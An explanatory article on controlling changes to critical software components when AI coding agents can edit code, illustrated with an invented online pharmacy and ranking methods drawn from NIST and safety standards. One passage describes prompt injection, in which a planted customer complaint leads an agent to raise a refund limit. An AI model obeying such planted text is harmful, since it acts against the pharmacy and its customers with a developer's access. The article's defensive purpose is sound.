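# Protecting critical software components when AI agents can change them

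## How software gets changed, and who can change it

A software system is made up of components, which are parts with a name and an owner, such as the service that logs people in or a library of code that several other parts share. A wrong change to most components causes a minor problem that is quickly fixed, such as a typo in a heading or a slow page. A few components are critical, meaning that a wrong change to them can seriously harm people, money, data or the service. Protecting critical components means putting stronger controls on who may change them, and how, than on the rest of the code.

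Software teams restricted access to payment code and customer databases long before AI could write code. They designed these controls assuming that a person would type each change, at human speed, and would know roughly which systems were dangerous to change. AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using tools such as file editors and command lines, make all of these assumptions less reliable.

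### An invented online pharmacy

Consider an invented online pharmacy that sells prescription medicines and sends them by post. Its software has ten components.

| Component of the invented pharmacy | What it does |
|---|---|
| Product search | Finds medicines by name or by complaint |
| Product pages | Show the description, pack size and price of each medicine |
| E-mail templates | Hold the wording of order confirmations and reminders |
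| Login | Checks that customers and staff are who they claim to be |
| Payment | Charges cards and pays refunds |
| Dose-limit check | Compares the dose on an order with the safe maximum and stops the order if it is too high |
| Shared number library | Rounds numbers and converts units, such as micrograms to milligrams, for other components |
| Session store | Keeps the record of which users have already logged in |
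| Order database | Holds every order, with the customer's name, address and medicines |
| Deployment pipeline | Tests, builds and releases new versions of the pharmacy's code |

AI agents write 200 changes a week to this software. Most adjust wording, page layout or search results, but the agents are not inherently limited to that kind of work.

### From an edited file to the live system

Suppose the invented pharmacy wants a lower maximum dose of a painkiller for patients over 75. The limit is a number in a file kept in a repository, a shared store of every version of the code. The software customers use is built from one line of those versions, called the main branch. The developer who takes the job edits the number on a separate branch, so the main branch stays unchanged. She then records the edit as a "commit" and uploads it, which programmers call pushing.

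Next she opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that others check and approve before it joins the main code. Part of the checking is automatic. Kumari explains in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* that a push can trigger tests, a check on whether the new code affects existing features, and a scan for security weaknesses. Engineers call this continuous integration. For the new dose limit, one test might place a pretend order for an 80-year-old at the old maximum and confirm that the dose check stops it.

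A colleague then reads the change. She may notice a problem that no test covers, such as a new limit in milligrams when the rest of the file uses micrograms. If she is satisfied, she approves the pull request, and someone merges the edit into the main branch.

On GitHub, the biggest platform for hosting code, a team can turn these habits into rules. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a repository's owners can require a set number of approving reviews, passing results from chosen automatic checks, and approval from a code owner (a person or team who must agree to changes in named files). They can also require a successful trial release before the merge, for example to a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing). According to Microsoft's *Branch protections rules and review requirements*, organisations that run GitHub on their own servers commonly require every change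 to go through a pull request, which blocks direct pushes to the main branch.

After the merge, an automated series of steps called the deployment pipeline builds the merged files into a program, tests it again and installs it on the servers that customers use. The lower limit then applies to real orders. If the limit is wrong, the team can take the old version from the repository and send it through the same steps, but this does not change orders that have already gone out.

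Someone has to turn on each of these rules. Even then, GitHub exempts people with administrator permissions from a branch's restrictions unless the team chooses to include them. Most developers may therefore think a repository is well protected when a few accounts can bypass its rules.

### Changing the live system directly

The second route skips the repository. Suppose a bug at the invented pharmacy has put the wrong delivery address on 300 orders. An engineer with the password to the order database connects and types a command that rewrites those records. A password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system is called a credential. The database checks that the credential is valid and then carries out the command. The change takes effect at once, without a pull request or code review.

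If the engineer gets the condition in the command wrong, the command may rewrite 300,000 records. The engineer can't restore the orders from the repository, because it stores code, not orders. Recovery depends on whether the pharmacy has a recent backup and whether the same credential could also delete it.

Cloud services, where a company rents its servers and storage from a provider, work in much the same way. Whoever holds the right key can use a control panel to stop a server, make private files public or change the payment component's settings. Teams keep this route open because damaged data needs repair and because, during an outage, an engineer may not have an hour to wait for a reviewer.

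Access to one route can also give access to the other, so protecting only one is not enough. The deployment pipeline needs credentials to install software on the live servers, and an approved edit to the pipeline can use those credentials for something else. Conversely, someone with an administrator's credential for the repository can turn off the review rules and then push any change they like.

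### Write access and two old rules about it

Write access is the ability to change code, settings, data or running systems, directly or through a credential. It often includes more than the person granting it intended. On GitHub, for example, a developer who is given write permission to a repository to fix a typo can also give approvals that count towards the required reviews, and can dismiss a colleague's objection if that colleague is unavailable. They can also set the result of an automatic check, unless the team has specified which application must report it.

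Security engineers have two long-standing rules for limiting such power. The first, least privilege, is that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. At the invented pharmacy, someone who edits e-mail templates doesn't need the order database, so they should not have its password.

Separation of duties is the rule that no one person or program can both make a sensitive change and approve it. For example, a developer who lowers a dose limit needs someone else to approve the change. An optional GitHub setting comes close to this rule by requiring someone other than the person who made the most recent push to approve it. This prevents a contributor from getting a harmless change approved and then adding something else to it before the merge without another person's approval.

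### What an AI agent adds

Unlike an ordinary program, an agent doesn't follow steps that someone wrote out beforehand. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes how the user states a task in everyday language and the model completes it by calling tools in a loop. An agent given the painkiller task might search the repository for the dose limit, read the file, edit it, run the tests, read the error message, edit again and open a pull request. The developer may see nothing until the pull request.

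Using AI to write code is now ordinary, at least by companies' self-reported figures for 2026. Google's chief executive said in *Cloud Next '26* that AI generates 75% of the company's new code (Pichai, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. GitHub found that over 40% of pull requests opened in September began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, as Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*.

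An agent often inherits the access of the person who started it. A coding agent on a developer's computer typically runs under the developer's account, so it can open the same files and use the same saved credentials. The invented pharmacy's order database can't distinguish the agent's commands from the developer's. Gumbley and Ryan point out in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* that developers usually work with elevated privileges, and that a compromised assistant can move from the developer's machine to live systems. An agent started to tidy the pharmacy's product pages may therefore be able to reach customers' orders with a single command.

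Broad access also makes some agents very useful. Anthropic describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of its model-training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the cluster, the group of machines running the jobs. Claude went through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it had isolated the debugging option at fault and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this took about two hours instead of two to three days. This is a single success, reported by the company that makes the product, but it shows why engineers grant this kind of access. The agent was also using the second route, where a bad guess can do damage before anyone has read it.

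Both of the old rules are harder to apply to agents. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it, but an agent's purpose changes with every request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" (GitLab is another code-hosting platform). Least privilege would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything. A person or program has to work out the new limits, and by then the agent has already read outside text that may have been written to influence it. Wiping the agent's memory between tasks would be safe, but it would also erase what the agent has learned.

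Separation of duties depends on knowing who made a change, which is unclear when an agent writes it. If a developer tells an agent to alter the payment component and then approves the result herself, two accounts may appear in the record, but only one person has considered the change. If she lets a second agent approve it, perhaps no person has considered it.

Unlike ordinary programs, agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text in something it reads for an instruction and follows it. For example, an agent at the invented pharmacy might be working through customer complaints about product search when it reads one that ends with a request to raise the refund limit to 10,000 pounds. A person would dismiss the request, but the agent might carry it out using the access of the developer who started it. A stranger with no account at the pharmacy could therefore change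 the refund limit using the developer's access. Gumbley and Ryan warn that harmful instructions can also arrive through outside tools that the agent connects to, files of standing rules that developers write for it, and code that the project takes from elsewhere.

Developers try to train models to ignore such text, but Christodorescu and colleagues see two obstacles. First, agents have to take some direction from what they read. An agent summarising one issue may find that it depends on another and sensibly summarise both, and it cannot use a new tool without following the tool's instructions. An attack differs in where the text came from and how far it shifts the task, but current agents have poor information about the source. Second, training can make a model likely to refuse a forbidden action but cannot guarantee that it will. A model that refuses 99% of the time still fails 1% of the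 time, and an attacker can keep trying. This is a strong reason to put limits outside the model, in the systems that hold the code and credentials, where a refusal does not depend on how the model interprets a sentence.

### Why one control for everything fails

The simplest policy treats every change alike. A team may end up with this policy by default, because GitHub applies a required number of approvals to a whole branch, regardless of which files a pull request changes.

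Suppose the invented pharmacy reviews every change as strictly as a change to payment, with two people spending an hour each. The agents' 200 changes a week would then take 400 hours to review, a full working week for ten people. A spelling correction in an e-mail template would wait in the same queue as a new refund rule. Anthropic expects a similar problem in its own work, where human review becomes the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. Agents' pull requests are not especially small, either. Rojas reports from GitHub's data that about 87% of them change more than one file, compared with 79% of pull requests in which GitHub detected no agent.

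Reviewers would probably not apply the strict rule carefully for long. Gumbley and Ryan describe approval fatigue, in which developers faced with rapid AI output come to trust it without understanding or verifying it. A reviewer who has just approved forty harmless layout changes is poorly prepared to catch one that alters how the pharmacy rounds a dose. That change would have two approvals on record whether or not the reviewers had understood it.

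Now suppose the pharmacy chooses a level of review that suits routine work, with one person spending five minutes on each change. The 200 changes then take about 17 hours a week, which is manageable, and five minutes is plenty for an e-mail template. But changes to the payment component and the dose-limit check also get five minutes, from whoever is free. A level in between has both problems. At 15 minutes per change, review takes 50 hours a week, more than one full-time job, and a change that could overdose a patient still gets only 15 minutes.

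Automatic tests help, and the pharmacy can run them on everything because they take little of anyone's time. But they catch only the mistakes that someone thought to test for, and they don't protect against the second route, since testing the payment code does nothing to stop an agent that holds the database password. The pharmacy has to allocate its reviewers' time and restrict its credentials according to how much harm a wrong change to each component could do.

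## Ranking components by the harm a wrong change can do

A team has to agree on which components matter most before it can give the dose-limit check more review time than an e-mail template. Engineers who build aircraft, cars and government systems have ranked software by importance for decades, and most of their methods start with the harm a component would cause if it went wrong. The ranking assigns each component a protection level, which determines the controls it gets. The invented pharmacy uses three levels: high, middle and ordinary.

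### From a function to a protection level

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the functions that the software performs, such as paying refunds or stopping an order when the dose is too high, and note which component performs each one.
2. For each function, write one sentence describing the worst credible result of a wrong change.
3. Rate that result as low, moderate or high for four kinds of harm: to people, money, data and the service.
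4. Take the highest of the four ratings. Low means the ordinary level, moderate means middle and high means high. A component with several functions gets the level of its most dangerous one.
5. Raise a middle level to high if the damage would reach many customers and nobody could undo it.

In step 2, a result is credible if someone who knows the system can describe each event between the change and the harm without assuming several unrelated failures. The wrong change may be deliberate, since an attacker can steer an agent through prompt injection. The team therefore has to consider how an attacker could exploit the component as well as what mistakes a developer might make.

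Teams often disagree about whether to count other safeguards when estimating the harm a wrong change can do. A sensible rule is to count a safeguard only if it works without the component and the same change could not disable it. For example, a broken dose-limit check does much less harm if a pharmacist recalculates every dose by hand, but she adds no protection if she packs whatever the check has passed.

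For step 3, the invented pharmacy writes down what each rating means. It considers the harm to one customer, or to the business in one day, so that it counts the number of customers only once, in step 5.

| Harm to | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Inconvenience or a minor injury | A significant injury that does not threaten life | Death or a life-threatening injury |
| Money | Less than £10,000 | £10,000 to £250,000 | More than £250,000 |
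| Data | No private data gets out, and staff can re-enter anything lost | A customer's private records get out, or a day's records disappear | The pharmacy permanently loses records it cannot work without |
| Service | Customers can still order, with some trouble | Customers cannot order, or staff cannot release repairs, for up to a day | No medicines go out for more than a day |

The procedure uses a component's highest harm rating because an average can hide a serious harm. For example, if a wrong change to the dose-limit check lets through a fatal dose, the harm to people is high, while the harm to money, data and the service may all be low. Counting low as one and high as three, the average is 1.5, which is closer to low than to high. The disadvantage of using the highest rating is that a component with four moderate ratings gets the same level as a component with one moderate and three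 low ratings.

Step 5 affects only the middle level. A low rating stays low because a minor fault, such as a typo, remains minor however many customers see it. The pharmacy also never lowers a level on the grounds that a fault would be easy to repair, because a quick repair depends on someone noticing the fault quickly.

### The federal scale behind the ratings

The pharmacy's scale adapts one that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, wrote for federal systems. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199, has agencies consider three kinds of loss. Confidentiality is lost when someone sees information they shouldn't, integrity when someone alters or destroys it without authority, and availability when people cannot access it. Agencies rate each loss as low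 if the harm would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic.

Harm to people counts as high rather than moderate if it includes loss of life or a serious life-threatening injury. The scale describes financial loss only as "minor", "significant" or "major", so the invented pharmacy had to choose its own figures.

FIPS 199 rates a system separately for loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each time using the highest rating among the types of information the system holds. In one of NIST's examples, a power plant's control system holds sensor readings and routine office records. A loss of integrity or availability would have a high impact for the readings but a low one for the office records, so the system is rated high for integrity and availability. The rule gives a low rating for confidentiality, but the plant's managers raise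 it to moderate because an intruder could learn how the system itself works.

Agencies then often reduce the three ratings to one. The White House's *FY26 Cybersecurity Priorities Memo* (2024) defines a high-impact system as one with at least one objective rated high. This is a cautious rule for a whole system, but a poor way to divide reviewers' time within it. If the invented pharmacy rated all its software as one system, everything, including the e-mail templates, would be rated high because of the dose-limit check. Organisations can make finer distinctions by subdividing the three impact levels, as *RA-2 Security Categorization* in NIST's catalogue of security controls allows, but rating each component separately makes still finer ones.

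Another limitation of FIPS 199 is that agencies rate information, and NIST assumes for simplicity that the rating also covers the programs that process it. This assumption can fail for the dose-limit check. A careful agency would rate the integrity of the list of maximum doses as high, but a developer could leave the list alone and reverse the comparison in the code, so that the check stops safe orders and passes dangerous ones. FIPS 199 also defines integrity in terms of unauthorised changes, but an agent that breaks the check while doing its assigned job may have had full permission. The pharmacy's procedure therefore covers any wrong change, whether or not it was authorised.

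### Software that is critical wherever it runs

In May 2021, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on cybersecurity, which led NIST to write a definition of critical software. NIST's *critical software*, an entry in the agency's glossary, covers any software that has at least one of five attributes, or that directly depends on software that has one. In plainer words, the software:

- runs with more power than ordinary programs, or manages the powers of others
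- has direct or privileged access to networks or computing resources
- controls access to data or to operational technology, meaning the systems that run machinery
- performs a function critical to trust, such as a security check
- works outside the normal trust boundaries with privileged access.

At the invented pharmacy, login meets the definition because it controls access to data, and the deployment pipeline meets it because it has privileged access to the live servers. On a plain reading, the dose-limit check has none of the five attributes, although it is the component whose failure could most directly kill someone.

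In its *Critical Software Definition*, NIST explains that whether a technology is called "critical" usually depends on what people use it for, whereas NIST's definition depends on properties that make software critical in most settings. A government buying thousands of products needs a test it can apply without studying every office that will install them. But this test misses software that is dangerous only because of one particular use.

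Alrich (2021) saw this problem shortly before NIST published its definition. He argued on his security blog that the term should also cover devices that perform critical functions, such as the relays in electric substations, and software that does critical work on general-purpose machines. NIST has since taken a similar position in *Software Security in Supply Chains*, where it says agencies may use the definition to inform their judgement of what is critical in context, but not to replace it.

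The US government also ranks systems by their value to it. An agency can name a system a High Value Asset on any of three grounds (NIST, 2021): its information is valuable to the government or its adversaries, the agency cannot carry out its main mission on time without it, or it helps keep civilian government as a whole secure. Only the third ground is close to the software definition, and a component like the dose-limit check would more naturally qualify under the second.

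Executive Order 14028 appears to be still in force, and NIST still publishes its definition of critical software. President Trump's cybersecurity order of June 2025 removed parts of a later Biden order, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction* notes that it did not amend Executive Order 14028. The requirements built on Executive Order 14028 have shrunk, however. The White House budget office had required agencies to collect statements from suppliers that they developed their software securely (Davis Wright Tremaine, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach*, 2026). In January 2026 the office's director, Russell Vought, ended that requirement and left agencies to set their own policies after assessing their own risks (Vought, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, 2026).

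Vought rescinded two memos by name, but not Young's *Protecting Critical Software Through Enhanced Security Measures* (2021), which covers how to protect software that meets the definition. None of this binds a private pharmacy. The five attributes are still a useful check on its own list, because a team thinking about patients and payments can easily overlook the programs that manage everyone's access.

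### Starting from the mission, or from card data

NIST also has a method that begins with an organisation's purpose. In its 2018 report IR 8179, *Criticality Analysis Process Model*, a team first decides how to do the analysis, then works down from the programme to its systems and from each system to its components. The team then compares the results from each level and resolves conflicts between them.

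For the invented pharmacy, the programme might be "get the right medicine to the right patient on time". The ordering system serves that purpose, and within it the dose-limit check clearly matters. This top-down approach identifies components that the five attributes miss. However, IR 8179 leaves each organisation to decide how much harm makes a component critical, so a team can use its process for steps 1 and 2 of the pharmacy's procedure but still needs a harm scale for step 3.

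Companies that accept cards also have to follow the payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS. It covers systems that store, process or transmit card data, systems with unrestricted connections to them, and anything else that could affect the security of that data. The pharmacy's payment component is therefore in scope, and so is a deployment pipeline that can replace the payment code. The dose-limit check is probably out of scope if the pharmacy properly separates it from those systems.

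A system is either in or out of PCI DSS scope, and the scope concerns only card data. A wrong change that lets anyone claim a £10,000 refund could cost the pharmacy a lot of money without exposing any card numbers. So although a PCI DSS scope diagram is a good source for the list of components, it doesn't show how to rank them.

### Scales from industries where software can kill

Engineers in industrial control, cars, aircraft and medical devices rank software by its effect on safety. Four widely used standards have different scales.

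| Standard | Where engineers use it | Classes, from least to most demanding | What decides the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Industrial safety systems | Safety integrity levels 1 to 4 | How much a safety function must reduce a risk |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | Ordinary quality management, then A to D | Severity, exposure and controllability |
| DO-178C | Aircraft | E to A | The worst effect a failure could have on the flight |
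| IEC 62304 | Medical device software | A to C | The injury the software could contribute to |

An A is the strictest class for aircraft software but the mildest for medical devices, so a team that borrows one of these letter scales should say which one it is using.

Under IEC 61508, engineers set a target level for a safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. For a function that works continuously, level 1 means fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average. Level 4 means fewer than one per 100 million hours. Software doesn't wear out like a valve, so engineers can rarely prove such a rate by calculation. The standard therefore calls for more rigorous development methods at each higher level.

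Aircraft engineers assign software a level from A to E based on how its failure would affect the flight. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, which normally means many deaths and the loss of the aircraft. Level B covers hazardous failures, C major ones and D minor ones, while E is for software whose failure would not affect safety. The DO-178C standard sets 71 objectives for level A software, 26 for level D and none for level E.

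IEC 62304 comes closest to the pharmacy's procedure. Software is in class C if it could contribute to death or serious injury, in class B if the possible injury is less serious, and in class A if it could not contribute to an unacceptable risk of injury. Developers may take account of safeguards outside the software, but they must assume the software will fail, because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a particular bug. The same reasoning supports leaving probability out of the pharmacy's ratings.

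ISO 26262 takes a different approach, which an example makes clearer. Suppose a software fault could turn off both of a car's headlights on an unlit road at night. An engineer might rate it as follows:

- **Severity:** The car could leave the road or hit someone, and the injuries could be fatal. This is S3, the top of the scale.
- **Exposure:** Cars spend perhaps 1% to 10% of their driving time on unlit roads at night, which gives E3 on a scale that ends at E4.
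- **Controllability:** At least 90% of drivers could probably brake and stop safely. This gives C2, one below the top.

The engineer looks up this combination in the standard's table and finds class B. A common shortcut is to add the numbers, which here gives 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. A total of 7 means class A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D, while anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. If fewer than 90% of drivers could stop safely, controllability would become C3, the total would be 9 and the fault would be class C.

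Controllability is also useful outside cars. A pharmacy customer can notice a wrong price and complain, but few patients could tell that a tablet is ten times too strong. Exposure is less useful. On the road, dangerous situations arise by chance, so a rare one deserves a lower class than a common one of the same severity. But an attacker who finds a weakness in a refund function can exploit it at any time, even if honest customers use the function only once a year.

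All four scales concern safety, so none would cover the full harm of stealing customers' medical records or emptying a bank account. The pharmacy could use IEC 62304 to check its rating for harm to people, but it would have to rate the other three kinds of harm separately.

### The ten pharmacy components

The table applies the five steps to the invented pharmacy. The levels in its last column are based only on each component's own function. Some of them will rise when the pharmacy traces which components rely on which.

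| Component of the invented pharmacy | Worst credible result of a wrong change | Highest harm rating | Level on its own function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product search | Customers cannot find a medicine by name and have to browse or phone | Service: low | Ordinary |
| Product pages | A page shows the wrong price or leaves out a warning | Money and people: low | Ordinary |
| E-mail templates | A badly worded reminder confuses customers, who phone to ask about it | Service: low | Ordinary |
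| Login | A stranger gets in as a pharmacist and approves a prescription that no doctor wrote | People: high | High |
| Payment | A thief pays himself refunds until the £600,000 refund account is empty | Money: high | High |
| Dose-limit check | A fatal dose goes out to a patient | People: high | High |
| Shared number library | A calculation gives a wrong figure | All four: low | Ordinary, for now |
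| Session store | Customers keep getting logged out, so nobody can finish an order until staff repair it | Service: moderate | Middle, for now |
| Order database | Every customer's name, address and medicines become public | Data: moderate, then raised | High |
| Deployment pipeline | Staff cannot release repairs for a day | Service: moderate | Middle, for now |

Login, payment and the dose-limit check rank high without adjustment. Step 5 raises the order database to high as well. Revealing one customer's medicines is a moderate harm on the invented pharmacy's scale, but a leak would affect every customer and nobody could make the records private again. Losing the data would be less serious, because the pharmacy makes a nightly backup that the database's own credential cannot delete.

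Two of the ordinary ratings depend on safeguards elsewhere. A wrong price or a missing warning on a product page does little damage, because the payment component uses a separate price list and every pack contains a printed leaflet. The e-mail templates hold only wording, and the program that sends the messages adds the links and rejects any link or phone number typed into a template. Without that restriction, a hijacked agent could direct every customer to a thief's payment page, and the templates would need a much higher rating. The pharmacy should record these reasons next to the ratings, so that a developer who later removes a safeguard knows which rating to reconsider.

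The three provisional ratings are probably too low. A false entry in the session store could make a stranger look like a logged-in pharmacist, but the harm depends on which components trust the entry. The same is true of a wrong figure from the number library or a harmful release from the pipeline.

### Ranking by past faults or by number of users

Some teams already rank components by their past faults, but this can't replace a ranking by harm, because past faults are a poor guide to how bad the next one would be. They are a good guide to where more tests would help, since code that has often broken tends to break again. If the pharmacy's dose-limit check has run for six years without a fault, it comes at the bottom of the list, even though a single wrong digit could kill someone. Fault records also become less reliable when agents take over the editing, because they mostly reflect mistakes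 that people made at human speed.

Another way to rank components is by number of users, which helps teams estimate how many customers an outage would affect and decide whom to call first when something breaks. At the pharmacy, product search would come first because almost everyone uses it. The dose-limit check would rank much lower, since it might stop only one order in 2,000. Most customers don't know the check exists, and staff would barely notice if it stopped working. A wrong change to it is therefore more dangerous, because nobody would complain until a patient was harmed.

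Rating by consequence leaves out how often things go wrong. Suppose product search at the invented pharmacy fails once a month and loses £8,000 in sales each time, or £96,000 a year. Suppose also that thieves empty the refund account once in ten years, at an average cost of £60,000 a year. Product search failures would then cost more per year, although product search has the lowest protection level.

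The pharmacy should fix product search, but it can absorb a loss of £8,000 far more easily than one of £600,000 in a day. It can also estimate the frequency of a monthly fault much better than that of a theft that has never happened. Ranking components by their fault records can therefore show where to spend money on tests and repairs, but ranking them by possible harm is a better basis for deciding who may change a component and who must approve the change.

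Consequence ratings also depend on which failures the raters think of. A team that never thinks of a stranger logging in as a pharmacist will rate the login component too low. It helps to have a pharmacist, a security engineer and someone who answers customer complaints list the worst outcomes separately before comparing their lists.

### How ratings go wrong

The most common error is to rate every component high. Owners risk blame if a rating proves too low, but usually face no consequences if it is too high. They may also describe the worst result they can imagine when asked for the worst credible one.

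Rating too many components high takes up reviewers' time. Suppose 20 of the pharmacy's 200 weekly changes affect high components, and two people each spend an hour on every one of them, for a total of 40 hours. Spending five minutes on each of the other 180 changes adds 15 hours, bringing the total to 55. If generous ratings increase the number of high changes to 100, the total rises to about 208 hours, just over half of the 400 hours it would take to review everything strictly. A team can limit inflated ratings by rejecting any high rating that lacks a specific sentence about who would be harmed and how. It can also compare components in pairs, for example by requiring an owner who rates product search high to explain why a bad search result is as serious as a fatal dose.

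A component's rating can also depend on how much influence its owners have. In the invented pharmacy, the payment team may have a director who speaks at every planning meeting, while one part-time engineer maintains the dose-limit check. If the two owners argue for their ratings against each other, the engineer may lose. An influential team may also push for a lower rating to avoid slow reviews. The pharmacy could have people from outside the owning team propose each rating, using a list of functions that omits the owners' names.

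The third error is to forget functions that people rarely use. A team that builds its list from last month's traffic will find search, login and payment. It may miss the recall function, which finds every customer who received a contaminated batch of medicine and which staff might need once in three years. At the pharmacy, this function is part of the order database, and a wrong change to that database could leave hundreds of patients without a warning. Legal duties, emergency instructions and the yearly calendar are better places to look for such functions than usage figures. Listing functions before components also helps, because people can't tell from a name like "order database" that a recall depends on that component.

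## Finding everything a critical component depends on

The invented pharmacy now has a list of critical components, but strict controls on those components alone would not fully protect them, because they depend on other code. The dose-limit check, for example, converts each dose to milligrams with a function in the shared number library, which is rated ordinary when judged on its own. If an agent tidying that library misplaces a decimal point, the check may read every dose as a tenth of its real size and let through up to ten times the safe maximum. The check's extra reviewers would not see the change, because the agent did not edit the check itself.

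A team therefore has to protect everything that could let a wrong change reach a critical component. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* has a similar rule that a component is critical if it allows "unmediated access" to another critical component. Access is unmediated when nothing checks what passes between the two components. The number library allows such access because the dose-limit check uses whatever figure the library returns.

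### The tracing procedure

The team can find these components by working backwards from the ones at the high level:

1. Write every high-level component on a list.
2. Take an item that nobody has examined yet, and ask what else someone could change that would alter what it does.
3. Add each answer to the list, unless it is already there, and mark it high.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the team has examined every item and nothing new appears.

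The procedure ends even if two components depend on each other, because the team examines each item only once. It also follows chains of dependencies of any length. For example, if the payment component relies on a library and the library relies on a settings file, a wrong setting can change what customers pay.

Programmers already trace single programs this way. *Program slicing*, which *Sub-Turing Islands in the Wild* (2019) credits to Weiser, picks out the statements that influence a chosen result. *Towards Evaluating Size Reduction Techniques for Software Model Checking* (2017) describes the usual algorithm. It uses a map of the program in which arrows link each instruction to the ones it depends on. It traces these arrows back from the chosen instruction and marks every instruction it reaches. Some arrows show that an instruction uses a value from another, as when the dose-limit check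 compares a converted dose. Others show that an instruction decides whether another runs at all, as when the check applies a lower limit only to patients over 75.

A trace of the dependencies between components has to cover data, settings and the build process as well as code, because a wrong change can arrive through any of them.

| What to follow | Example at the invented pharmacy | How a wrong change could do harm |
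|---|---|---|
| Code | The number library | A faulty conversion hides an overdose |
| Data formats | The order record, which holds doses in micrograms | Another component starts writing milligrams, and the check reads 5 milligrams as 5 micrograms |
| Settings | A switch that makes the dose-limit check warn instead of stop | Staff miss the warning and send the order |
| Credentials | The key that lets login write to the session store | Another program uses the key to add a false entry |
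| Build steps | The script that assembles each release | The script packs an old file of dose limits |
| Outside packages | A free package that reads prescription files | A new version misreads a decimal comma |

Agents make outside packages riskier. According to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, AI assistants frequently suggest packages that don't exist, and attackers register malicious packages under those names. Any package new to a critical component's code therefore needs to be checked before anyone installs it.

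The trace will also reach software that the pharmacy can't review, such as the operating system on its servers. The pharmacy still chooses which version to install, so it can protect the file that records that choice.

Marking everything high is sometimes too strict. For example, one setting at the pharmacy controls how many copies of the payment component run at once. Setting it too low could stop customers from ordering for a few hours, but it could not make the component charge the wrong amount. If an item can only stop a critical component, the team can rate it by the harm a stoppage would cause, which puts this setting at the middle level.

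### How far to follow the connections

NIST's definition of critical software also follows dependencies, but in the opposite direction. A program that directly depends on a critical login library is itself critical. The number library has none of NIST's five attributes and contains no component that has one, so it would not qualify as critical, even though payment and the dose-limit check rely on it.

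NIST narrows the definition further with the word "direct", which covers components that are part of the software and necessary for it to run, but not the services of independent products. This suits a government buyer, who wants to know which products contain something sensitive. A team that writes its own code also needs to know what the sensitive part relies on.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Guidance for PCI DSS Scoping and Network Segmentation* (2017) advises companies that handle payment card data to assume that everything is in scope for the security standard until they have verified otherwise. A company starts with the systems that handle card data, then looks for every system, process and person able to "interact with or influence" them. These include servers that distribute software updates, check passwords or store logs, even if they never hold a card number.

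Companies have long argued about where to stop tracing connections. Jacob Ansari, who assesses companies against the standard, called this the "connected to connected to" problem in an interview for the PCI Security Standards Council. For example, a laptop might connect to an update server that connects to the card systems. Under the guidance, the laptop is out of scope only if it can neither reach the card systems through the update server nor weaken their security controls, regardless of how many steps lie between them. The pharmacy can use the same rule to decide where to stop tracing a chain of dependencies.

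### Tracing the invented pharmacy

Four of the ten components start on the list: login, payment, the dose-limit check and the order database. The team examines them in turn, then whatever they depend on.

| Component examined | Other components that could alter its behaviour | New on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Session store, deployment pipeline | Session store, deployment pipeline |
| Payment | Number library, order database, deployment pipeline | Number library |
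| Dose-limit check | Number library, deployment pipeline | Nothing |
| Order database | Deployment pipeline | Nothing |
| Session store | Deployment pipeline | Nothing |
| Deployment pipeline | None of the other nine | Nothing |
| Number library | Deployment pipeline | Nothing |

Seven of the ten components are now rated high. The other three, product search, product pages and e-mail templates, stay ordinary. The pharmacy would have found the same seven by starting with only login, payment and the dose-limit check, because payment depends on the order database.

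The trace settles the three provisional ratings by showing that other components accept an entry in the session store as proof of login, that a fault in the number library can cause an overdose or a wrong refund, and that whoever controls the pipeline can replace any component.

### Making the critical set smaller

Strict controls on seven components out of ten would bring back much of the reviewing that the ranking was meant to avoid. The number library is the most wasteful case, because most of its 20,000 lines do things like formatting pack sizes for the product pages.

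The team can use slicing, which traces backwards through the library's code, to find the lines that can affect the amounts payment charges or refunds and the dose that the check compares. At the invented pharmacy, this marks only 600 lines. The true number may be smaller, because standard slicing can keep more code than necessary, as *Abstract Program Slicing* (2016) explains. It follows every value in a calculation, including one that cannot change the result, such as a figure that the program adds and then subtracts again. This error is tolerable because a few extra lines only take some time to review, and leaving out a line that matters could let an overdose go unnoticed.

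The team moves the 600 lines into a separate module with its own owner and tests. Payment and the dose-limit check then load the new module instead of the old library, which leaves 19,400 lines outside the critical set.

Suppose 10 of the agents' weekly changes affect the number library. Before the split, two people would each spend an hour on every change, for a total of 20 hours a week. If the changes are spread evenly across the library's lines, 3% of the changes, or about one every three weeks, affect the 600 critical lines. If those changes still take two people an hour each and the others take five minutes, the average weekly total falls to about an hour and a half.

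Moving code to another file does not by itself isolate it. If the new module gets its rounding rules from the old library, it still depends on that library's 19,400 lines. If the payment component still loads the old library to format dates, all of the library's code runs inside that component, with access to its memory and credentials. The critical module must not rely on ordinary code, although ordinary code can safely use the module as long as it cannot change it.

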